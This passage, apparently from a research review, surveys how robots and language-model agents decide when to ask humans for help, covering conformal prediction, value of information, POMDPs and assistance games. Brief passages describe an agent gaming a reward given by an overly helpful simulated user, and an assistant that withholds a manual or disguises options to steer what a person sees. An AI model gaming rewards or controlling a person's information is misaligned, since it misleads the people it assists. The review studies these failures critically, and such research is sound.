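The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that in nine scenarios the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15. With ε = 0.2, k is 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.60, so the cutoff is 0.40.

Now the robot must choose between a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.42, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.30, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot goes ahead, even though that option's probability is only slightly above one half.

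The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked by score with the other nine. Its score is therefore among the lowest eight 80 per cent of the time, and then the right option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some letters over others, the plans still met the 85 per cent target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67.

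### What the guarantee covers

The 80 per cent in the example is an average over all scenarios and all possible calibration sets. A robot could meet it by handling every easy instruction correctly and failing on most of the hard ones. A small calibration set can also be unrepresentative. With nine scenarios, there is a 1 per cent chance that the options the robot keeps will include the right one less than about 46 per cent of the time. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, that figure rises to about 81 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 and made the cutoff slightly stricter to be 99 per cent confident of meeting the target. Labelling the scenarios took them an hour and a half for one-step tasks and about four hours for longer tasks.

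The guarantee applies to the plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85 per cent. The robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed the task only 76 per cent of the time.

It also assumes that the helper always replies and always picks the right option if it is offered. In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help 67 per cent of the time. If people chose wrongly in a tenth of those cases, the guaranteed rate could fall from 85 to about 78 per cent. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest including human error in later versions. How people choose from such sets is also uncertain. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers lack a deep understanding of prediction sets as a decision aid for people.

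The rule does not depend on how harmful a mistake would be. In the two-office example, a robot that is 75 per cent sure of its location and uses a cutoff of 0.40 will turn without asking, whether a wrong turn loses 10 or 1,000. Judged by the value of information, asking would be worth a penalty of up to 5 in the first case and far more in the second. A designer can lower ε, but the robot will then ask more often about everything, including choices that hardly matter.

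### Whole tasks and routes

Most tasks involve more than one decision, and a small chance of error at each adds up. If the right action is in the set 95 per cent of the time at each of ten independent steps, it is in the set at all ten steps only 60 per cent of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because each action affects what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated KnowNo on whole tasks, scoring each task by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. They tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the robot only partly knew. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, it completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent without help. But it asked at least one question in 92 per cent of the tasks.

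Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, extended the idea to robots that follow written directions through a building, where routes vary in length and the available moves change at every step. They also use the worst step of each route, after adjusting the scores for the robot's confidence. In simulation they let the robot ask whenever its set exceeded a chosen size:

| Robot asks when the set contains | Ask rate | Successful routes |
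|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first requests helped most. Each percentage-point increase in the rate of asking raised the success rate by about 0.9 points at first, but by 0.2 points between the last two rows. The helper was a program that always knew the right move. Feliren and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't extend to these assisted routes, because help changes where the robot goes. Even without help, the guarantee requires the new routes to resemble those used for calibration. In unfamiliar buildings, coverage of whole routes missed the target for five of the six combinations of robot policy and dataset.

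*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts conformal prediction to experts who only sometimes give feedback. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists methods that distinguish ambiguous instructions from difficult ones. The distinction matters because the user can clarify an instruction but may not know how to do the task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model output two numbers, one for how much the request leaves unspecified and one for its confidence in its next action.

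### Language-model agents that calculate the value of a question

Software agents that book flights or shop online also have to decide whether to ask what a user wants. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison from the two-office example to these agents. The language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it then predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

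Unlike KnowNo, this method takes the stakes into account. In one test, the agent had to identify either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a patient's illness, for a reward of 10, and it kept asking questions longer when identifying the illness. The table compares the method's average score with the best result from the alternatives, whose settings Dong and colleagues tuned separately for each penalty for asking.

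| Price per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best alternative was never to ask. An agent with accurate probabilities can't do worse on average than one that never asks, since it asks only when it expects to gain. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less reliable for illnesses than for animals. The agent also chose from a fixed list of questions, so the test didn't measure whether it could come up with good ones.

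*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explicitly formulates the problem as a POMDP, with the user's intention as the hidden part of the state. Exact planning is impossible when intentions, questions and answers can be any sentence, so the paper's method, REVOIR, plans only one question ahead, using a short list of possible intentions that a language model proposes and weights.

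REVOIR also allows for users who correct mistakes without being asked. Suppose a user asks for "the cup", and the assistant believes there is a 75 per cent chance that they mean the red one and a 25 per cent chance that they mean the green one. Fetching the right cup earns a reward of 10, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1. If the assistant has only one try, the expected reward is 7.5 for fetching the red cup and 9 for asking first. But if the user can send it back for the other cup, fetching the red one at once has an expected reward of 10 − 0.25c, where c is the penalty for the correction and the second trip. Asking first is then better only if c is above 4. This reasoning does not apply to mistakes that the assistant cannot undo, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

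In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A language model that the benchmark's developers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

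In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, users could correct wrong answers. REVOIR then relied more on corrections and needed fewer clarifications overall, while the other methods needed more. General-purpose reasoning models asked very few questions when set to reason longer, apparently because they spent the extra effort on their answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models in place of users throughout and say that testing with real people is an important next step.

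A robot may also need to work out what is causing the ambiguity. "Bring me the cup" is unclear if the robot sees three cups or if it sees none, and each case calls for a different question. *SG-CoT* (2026) has a language model consult a scene graph, a structured description of the objects in view, to find the cause before asking. *CIRRA* (2026) adds a short list of possible answers to each question and restricts them to things the robot can do and places in the home, so that the user isn't offered a choice the robot can't carry out.

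### Learning what to ask by trial and error

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated household robot to search, ask and act with a single policy. A user asks for an object without saying which one. The robot, which sees only what its camera shows, has to explore until it has found the candidates, ask yes-or-no questions about their colour, size or location, and deliver the right one.

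A robot could in principle learn the value of asking from the final reward alone, but it would first have to ask a useful question by chance and then act correctly on the answer. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded the robot only for completing the task, it never succeeded. Adding rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up the right object, raised its success rate to 35 per cent in unfamiliar homes. The rate reached 90 per cent only when they also rewarded useful questions, which another language model with full access to the simulator had identified in advance.

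When the policy faced new kinds of ambiguity, such as four similar objects after training with two, its success rate fell to 65 per cent and it asked 2.5 times as many questions as necessary. The simulated user always answered yes or no, so the robot could not learn what to do when nobody replies.

Training against a simulated user can also fail if that user is too helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that earns a reward when an answer makes the user's goal clearer. If the simulated user reveals the goal in answer to even a vague question, the agent can earn the reward without learning to ask good questions.

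### Learning when an operator can help

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) considered a robot that explores tunnels and similar places while a remote operator supervises it. Sometimes the robot gets stuck or keeps covering the same ground, and the operator can then place a waypoint on the map for it to drive to. The operator has other work, though, and may not always choose a good waypoint.

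The POMDP has only two actions, to continue or to alert the operator. The hidden state includes the robot's situation, the terrain, the operator's expertise and whether help would be useful at that moment. A neural network compresses recent observations into a list of numbers, z, which replaces the belief over this state, so nobody has to specify the probabilities a planner would need to update that belief. The observations include the robot's speed, newly explored area, local obstacle maps and the time since the last alert.

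With a belief, a designer can check whether the robot thinks it is stuck. The numbers in z have no such meaning, and nothing guarantees that they preserve everything relevant. To encourage the network to keep useful information, Jiang and colleagues also trained it to make two predictions from z:

- autonomous progress, or how well the robot will do if it continues alone
- human helpfulness, or how much progress is likely to follow an intervention

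Helpfulness here means the result of the help, whereas Nanavati and colleagues used the word for a person's willingness to give it. The robot decides when to send an alert using a third output, rather than directly from the two predictions. This output estimates the long-term reward for each of the two actions, and the robot takes the action with the higher estimate.

Jiang and colleagues trained the policy offline, from records of 134 simulated exploration episodes, so it couldn't try out alerts during training. Offline training can easily overestimate the value of actions that rarely occur in the records. They used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for such actions. To add variety, they used a model of where novices and experts place waypoints, which they had fitted to data from 27 people.

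In new simulated environments, the robot using the learned policy explored 232 square metres with expert-like help and 217 with novice-like help. It explored 199 and 190 with a fixed-threshold rule that sent an alert when the robot stopped moving or stopped finding new ground for 10 to 12 seconds. With a version of LinUCB, which ignores the long-term effects of its choices, it explored 224 and 206. When the two predictions were removed from the learned policy, the robot explored slightly less than with LinUCB, at 220 and 199 square metres.

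The researchers also replayed 40 randomly chosen situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention, which is good evidence that the help itself caused the gain.

### Rewards for alerts that nobody answers

The policy depends heavily on how the reward treats alerts. In each time step, the robot gets +1 if it explores new ground and −1 if it doesn't. The reward for an alert depends on what follows:

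| After the alert | Robot makes progress | Robot makes no progress |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervenes | 6 to 11 | −1 |
| Operator does not intervene | −1 | +1 |

Jiang and colleagues give +1 for an unanswered request from a stuck robot (the bottom right corner) because the robot did need help. This keeps the policy from learning that it was wrong to ask just because the operator was busy. But it also means that a stuck robot always does better to send an alert than to stay silent, however unlikely a reply is. A HOP-POMDP robot kept asking at an empty office when unanswered requests carried no penalty, and here the robot earns a reward for each one. The reward therefore does little to teach the policy when the operator is likely to be available.

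Answered alerts raise a different problem. The reward for progress after an intervention is

1 + 10 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

where Δ is the increase in explored area. Even a tiny increase earns about 6, while 5 units of area earn 10.9 and 50 earn 11.0. The formula doesn't ask whether the robot would have made the same progress alone. If the operator always responds, a robot that considered only the immediate reward would send an alert whenever the chance of progress afterwards was above about 30 per cent, even if it was certain to make progress without help.

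The trained policy instead sent most of its alerts when it predicted little autonomous progress, and more of them when it also predicted that help would be useful. This may be because the records contain few interventions for a robot that is doing well, so conservative Q-learning would have kept the estimated value of alerts in that situation low. If so, the same reward might produce many more alerts with different data.

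The simulated operators responded immediately and varied only in where they placed the waypoint, so the tests could not reveal a problem with unanswered alerts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real operators may delay or ignore alerts. If an operator usually takes 20 seconds to respond, it would help to send an alert before the robot is completely stuck, but these tests could not show whether the policy does so early enough.

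### Twenty people and a real robot

The physical study provides a better test. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions: one with no alerts, one with fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. Throughout each session they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly in its camera images.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
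|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14 per cent more ground and sent fewer alerts with the learned policy than with fixed thresholds, and participants reported a lower workload. These differences were statistically significant, but those in recovery time and trust were not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust may have been slightly higher with fixed thresholds because those alerts came when people would expect them, after the robot had visibly stopped.

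Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight successful alerts per session with fixed thresholds and seven with the learned policy. The learned policy therefore mainly removed unsuccessful alerts, reducing them from about nine to four. The figures don't show how many of those four went unanswered and how many led to a poor waypoint. A designer would need to know, because unanswered alerts call for better timing, while poor waypoints call for a more skilled operator or a clearer request.

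The study is strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can improve on a simple rule with real people, but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. Participants didn't try LinUCB or a rule based only on the two predictions. In simulation, both had come closer to the learned policy than the fixed thresholds did.

### Learned policies compared with explicit human models

The main advantage of learning is that the robot can use information that nobody knows how to put into an observation table. It would be very hard to write down the probability that a novice's waypoint will help, given the last few minutes of driving and a map of nearby obstacles, but the network estimated it from records. The network also distinguished needing help from being able to benefit from it, a difference that a single accuracy figure for each person cannot represent.

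However, the training or testing procedure often still contains a model of the human. The user always answers in Ramrakhya and colleagues' work, the helper always knows the right move in Feliren and colleagues', and simulated operators respond immediately in Jiang and colleagues'. Oracular POMDPs make much the same assumptions. A designer can change the availability in an explicit model from 1 to 0.7 and solve the problem again, but in a learned policy the assumption has either shaped the training data or gone untested, and correcting it may require new records that include people who didn't reply.

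Changing the penalty for asking a question causes a similar difficulty. If the penalty in the two-office example rises from 1 to 6, a planner immediately computes that a robot with a 0.75 belief should stop asking. Dong and colleagues' agent can adjust in the same way, because the penalty is one of its inputs. Ramrakhya and colleagues had to train a separate policy for each limit on the number of questions. With KnowNo, a designer can change ε and recalculate the cutoff from the same 400 scenarios, but can't enter a penalty for asking.

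Learned policies are also less able to find out about a particular person. Nanavati and colleagues' planner can make a request partly to learn how helpful someone is. Jiang and colleagues' policy can pick up signs of an operator's skill from its recent observations, but it can't experiment during training because it learns from recorded data, and its parameters stay fixed once it is in use. Jiang and colleagues list models of individual users, learning during operation, and teams of robots that compete for one operator's attention as future work. With several robots, a reward for unanswered alerts could do more harm, because every stuck robot would keep signalling to an operator already helping another.

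## What treating a person as a sensor leaves out

Most of the models described so far use people only as sources of answers, but they make different assumptions about who those people are and how asking affects them.

| Model | Who is asked | What they know | Can they be silent or wrong? | Does asking change them? | Cost in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracular POMDP (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso) | An oracle, from any state | The full state | Neither | No | Fixed penalty per question |
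| Action queries (Doshi-Velez and colleagues) | An expert | The best action | Sometimes wrong | No | Fixed penalty per question |
| HOP-POMDP (Rosenthal and colleagues) | Whoever works where the robot is | The robot's location | Both | No | Penalty per answer, set for each person |
| Targeted queries (Hoelscher and colleagues) | A helper who can open boxes | One property of one box | Neither | No | Time only |
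| HARPS (Burks and colleagues) | A remote observer | Where a target is, relative to a landmark | Both | No | Fixed penalty per question |
| Helpfulness model (Nanavati and colleagues) | Someone the robot meets repeatedly | The way to a room | May not help | Yes, through frequent requests | Fixed penalty per request |
| Trust model (Mangalindan and colleagues) | A supervisor | How to do the task | Neither | Yes, through trust | Lower team score |
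| KnowNo (Ren and colleagues) | A user | The right next step | Neither | No | None |
| Shared attention (Wang and colleagues) | One person with several agents | A missing requirement | May be slow, never wrong | No | Separate penalties for notifying, answering and delay |

Leaving facts about the person out of a model does not automatically make it wrong. Let h stand for everything relevant that the model omits, such as what the person can see, what they want and what they think the robot is doing. The observation function then contains an average over h:

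O(s, ask, o) = Σₕ P(h | s) · P(o | s, h)

If the robot asks only one question and these averages are right, its belief about s will be the same as if the planner had included h. Mistakes arise when h also affects another answer, the person's later behaviour or the reward. Repeated questions are the simplest case, since a person who was out for one request is probably still out for the next.

### Partial views, beliefs and shared mistakes

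The HOP-POMDP has a separate accuracy for each person, so it can represent someone who doesn't know the building well. But it cannot represent why someone makes a mistake, which matters if two people are wrong for the same reason.

Suppose two people work in each office of the two-office example, and each names the right office 80 per cent of the time. The robot has taken B, and one of them says "office 3", which raises the probability of office 3 from 0.25 to 0.57. Turning now has an expected reward of 1.4. If the other person's mistakes are independent, asking that person too raises the expected reward to 5, after the penalty of 1. But if both people rely on the same outdated door sign, their answers will always match, and the robot will lose 1 and learn nothing from the second answer. None of the models in the table includes shared mistakes. Most have only one helper, so the omission matters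 mainly for the HOP-POMDP, in which a robot may pass dozens of offices.

People's beliefs about the robot matter mainly when they advise it on actions, because they may be wrong about where it is going. Mangalindan and colleagues' trust variable represents how much the supervisor thinks they can rely on the robot, but not their beliefs about its destination or what it already knows.

Some of this literature also models what people want. Doshi-Velez and colleagues inferred rewards from an expert's advice, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the user's intention the hidden part of the state. The HOP-POMDP leaves out goals by design, because its helpers only report the robot's location. The helpers' own goals, such as finishing their work, appear only through their availability and the cost of asking them.

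### Consent and burden

Helping the robot is part of a supervisor's job but not an office worker's. The HOP-POMDP includes a penalty for interrupting each worker, but it does not represent whether that person agreed to take part. Rosenthal and Veloso's later formula and Nanavati and colleagues' model do include the probability that a person agrees to a particular request, but in both, a refusal affects the plan only by making future help seem less likely. A planner would treat somebody who says "please stop asking me" as a person who rarely helps, and the robot might ask again if the possible reward were large enough.

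A penalty for asking gives such a person little protection. For their building, Rosenthal and colleagues set the reward at 100 for arriving and −1 per answer. Ignoring discounting, a successful trip with 99 interruptions therefore scores higher than a failed trip with none. If the penalty is the same for everyone, interrupting one person 20 times also scores the same as interrupting 20 people once each. A designer can respect a refusal by removing the query action at that person's office, so that no reward can outweigh the refusal. Existing planners can handle this.

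Adding everybody's costs together can also hide a transfer of work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent can search existing records for missing information or ask a person. If the agent has to stop searching once it asks, the lowest expected total cost is 3.60. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question when it finds the answer, the total falls to 3.55. The agent then asks sooner, and the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The expected cost of delay and searching falls by 0.80, while the expected cost of notifying the person and getting answers rises by 0.75. This may suit a manager who benefits from the faster work, but it is harder to justify if the extra questions go to a passer-by who gets nothing in return.

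### One person and several robots

When several robots or software agents share a helper, each question can delay the others. A simple solution would be to give every question a priority score and have the person answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues proved that no score calculated from each task alone always gives the best order. In their example, the person can answer one question per period, and each agent can search its records while it waits:

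| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B need an answer, the person should start with A, for an expected total cost of 6.100 instead of 6.135. If C needs one too, the person should start with B, for a cost of 7.360 instead of 7.650. Agent A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free to help C in the next period.

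An exact plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues' method first solves each task alone and each pair of tasks together. From these solutions it calculates a "price of attention" for each pair, the extra expected cost when the two tasks share one person instead of each having their own. For example, suppose two agents have no other work, only the person can answer them, and their delays cost 4 and 1 per period. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent agent waits an extra two periods on average, so the price is 2. The method adds these prices to the costs of the separate tasks to estimate the future cost of each decision.

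In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the optimum. Its average cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than those of three standard rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a test where language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks.

In this model, the person is still a kind of sensor, though one with a queue. The person is as likely to respond after fifty questions as after one. The model also assumes a central controller that knows the state of every task. Wang and colleagues summarize earlier work on robot teams, including a system in which robots bid for help and consider what they would learn about the operator's performance.

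Real operators also differ in how they divide their attention. *Attune* (Zhou, 2026) presents a tool that records where people look while they supervise several robots and helps them explain why their gaze shifted. Gaze patterns varied between operators, so an allocation method that assumes everyone is equally available may suit some of them poorly.

### Modelling a teacher's intentions

An alternative is to model the person as another agent, with their own intentions and beliefs. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, moved toward this with a simulated robot that learned a simple task from a human teacher. The teacher wanted one of three balls at one of four distances from another ball, giving 24 possible tasks. The teacher's only signal was pressing the space bar to show approval.

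A person pressing the key might be approving the ball, the ball next to it or the distance between them, or might have pressed it by accident. The hidden state therefore included the reason for each press. In the model, an accidental press had a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring in each half-second, or about 0.6 accidents per minute. The robot looked 2.5 seconds ahead and chose actions that would reduce its uncertainty about the task, such as lighting up a ball and waiting for a reaction. It finished when it was more than 98 per cent sure of the task.

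Twenty-two people acted as teachers, and four others controlled a comparison robot out of the teachers' sight. The results suggested that the POMDP robot coped with teachers' mistakes and identified tasks accurately. However, Woodward and Wood chose the timing of the simulated teacher's reactions by intuition and suggested that later systems could learn it from observations.

A companion paper, *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012), proposed a much richer model called an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). Its hidden state includes a model of the teacher, who may also have a model of the robot. The robot can then hold beliefs about what the teacher thinks the robot believes. This nesting has to end at some level with a simpler model of either the teacher or the robot.

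Woodward and Wood expected useful behaviours to follow from this without a designer programming each one. A robot might interrupt a teacher to say that it already understands one step but not another, or explain that the teacher has misunderstood its question. In the office building, a robot that inferred that a visitor was directing it to the lobby could say that it needed to get to the laboratory. A HOP-POMDP planner gives the robot no reason to do this, because the visitor's belief is not part of the state.

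The I-POMDP paper proposed an approach but included no experiment. The computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting and the number of steps planned ahead, and Woodward and Wood left open how deep the nesting should go.

### Teams in which both sides make mistakes

Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested a simpler agent model with people. In mixed-initiative teaming, either the person or the robot can take control. Participants drove a simulated robot across an 8 by 8 grid of ice. If the robot entered a slippery square, it fell and returned to the start. The person's view of which squares were slippery was 90 per cent accurate in clear air but only 40 per cent accurate in fog. The robot's view was 75 per cent accurate everywhere.

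The person's view was therefore more reliable than the robot's in clear air but less reliable in fog. If half the squares were foggy, the person's average accuracy would be 65 per cent, and a robot that used this single figure would prefer its own view everywhere, even in clear air. A sensor model with a separate accuracy for each place could avoid this mistake, provided the designer knew where the fog was.

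Each time the person chose a move, the robot could carry it out, block it or replace it, with or without an explanation. The hidden state included the person's tendency to comply, which the robot estimated from their reactions. The robot did not estimate what the person could see, and in the model both the person and the robot knew the reward.

Natarajan and colleagues first compared ways for a robot to intervene, using the same fixed rule for when it should intervene. In the data they analysed from 29 people, teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants liked this least. Most preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why, although explanations did not significantly improve the score.

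In a second study, with data from 25 other people, the adaptive policy scored significantly higher than the fixed rule. Seventeen participants preferred the adaptive policy, five the fixed rule, and three did not answer. Natarajan and colleagues caution that the preference result needs more data. Each person also played only two rounds with each policy, too few to show how compliance changes over time.

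The whole system worked better in the study, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from modelling compliance, because the adaptive policy also searched through possible future moves while the fixed rule used a short-range plan. In simulation, the same kind of search did worse without a human model, but the study did not test that version with people.

### When only the person knows the goal

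Natarajan and colleagues' robot knew what its partner was trying to achieve. But in a partially observable assistance game, only the person knows the goal, described by θ, though the person and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Each sees only part of the world's state, s, and chooses actions, a_H for the person and a_R for the robot, based on what they have seen. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard, so the problem is probably harder than planning for one robot in a POMDP.

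In such a game, anything the person says or does can also reveal what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the other. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

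Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 that the person wants the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Somebody working alone would always do this for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one. If the robot treats the person that way, Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top. A person who wants the wide shape cannot prevent this, because putting their own block on top would convince the robot that they want the tall one. The same happens whenever the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is below one third.

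But the person knows that the robot is watching. Suppose they expect it to reason as above and to choose between its two moves by a softmax, so that it usually but not always makes the move with the higher value. With a softmax parameter of 1, the person's expected rewards are:

| Person's move | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

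Somebody who wanted the tall shape would do better to put a block on top, since this leaves the robot less doubt. A block at the side therefore signals that the person wants the wide shape. A robot that makes this inference puts its own block at the side too, whatever probability it initially assigned to each shape. Answers in words can work the same way. If a robot asks "Which office is this?" and the person replies "Office 2, and the meeting room is next door", the extra information suggests that they want the robot to go to the meeting room.

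This interpretation helps only if people send such signals. With a starting probability of 0.25, the robot that treats people as if they worked alone earns 1.5 on average. The robot that looks for signals earns 2 with a person who sends them, but only 1.25 with a person who places blocks as if alone. The robot that looks for signals therefore does better on average if more than a third of people send them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot has another advantage, because the person can always get the shape they want by choosing the right move. They tested their method on calculated examples, not with people.

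### From assistance games back to POMDPs

Once a designer specifies how the person will act for each state s and goal θ, an assistance game becomes an ordinary POMDP. The person's actions are again observations, but their probabilities depend on θ as well as s. The person may also change the world, which a HOP-POMDP helper does not do.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant used neural networks to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and chose its own actions with a tree search. With a simulated person, it built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation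 and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. If somebody removed one wrong block, it might remove others like it.

An assistant may also have to learn people's preferences while it works. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers an assistant that plays the same game repeatedly and sees the person's action and the resulting reward, but never the preference behind them. The assistant therefore cannot work out what reward a different response would have earned, whereas a robot that learns which office it was in can calculate what the other turn would have earned.

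Modelling the person as an agent can also give an assistant a reason to control what the person sees. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting.

The model assumes that people choose by a softmax, which means they make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With a softmax parameter of 1, the person earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the best assistant withholds the manual. A person who always picked the better setting would earn 4 with either, so the reason for withholding the manual depends entirely on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

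In another example, an assistant disguises a person's options to find out which kind of computer they prefer. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the person and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions, they can act optimally without such tactics. This supports letting robots ask direct questions, although real questions take time and people can misunderstand them.

### When the simpler model is enough

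Rosenthal and colleagues noted that joint models of a robot and a human are harder to solve because their state spaces are exponentially larger. If the state for their 60-place map also included one person's guess about where the robot was heading, it would have 3,600 combinations. Adding five levels of trust would raise that to 18,000, far more than exact methods can handle. Size has become a weaker objection to joint models since 2011, as approximate methods have improved and Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant could handle an enormous number of goals.

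A stronger defence is that assumptions about human behaviour are hard to check. A robot can estimate a person's availability by counting replies, but it cannot directly observe what that person thinks the robot believes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a person's tastes and errors as hidden, yet assumes that both the person and the machine know the probability distributions they come from, which is a strong assumption to make about a passer-by.

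Plausible assumptions about people can also be badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two human models that chose actions mainly to maximize reward. In three minutes these models completed around 80 per cent of a house, while real people completed 25 per cent. The models also predicted people's individual actions poorly. Models that only imitated people predicted actions better but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning produced the best assistants, but this still required recordings of people doing the same task.

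Modeling the person as a sensor is usually enough for a robot that occasionally asks one person where it is. The person can see the answer, and their own goals give them little reason to say something else. Misjudging their accuracy will do more harm than leaving out their opinion of the robot. Treating people as sensors is more likely to change the robot's decision when several helpers rely on the same information, when robots compete for one person's help, or when the person's answer depends on a goal the robot does not know.

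A designer can test whether an omitted fact matters by adding it as a single hidden variable, solving the problem again and comparing the robot's actions. In the two-office example with γ = 0.95, adding a variable for whether the person is present changes the robot's first action from B to C. Adding a variable for whether the person likes robots would not change its actions if the person answered the same way regardless.
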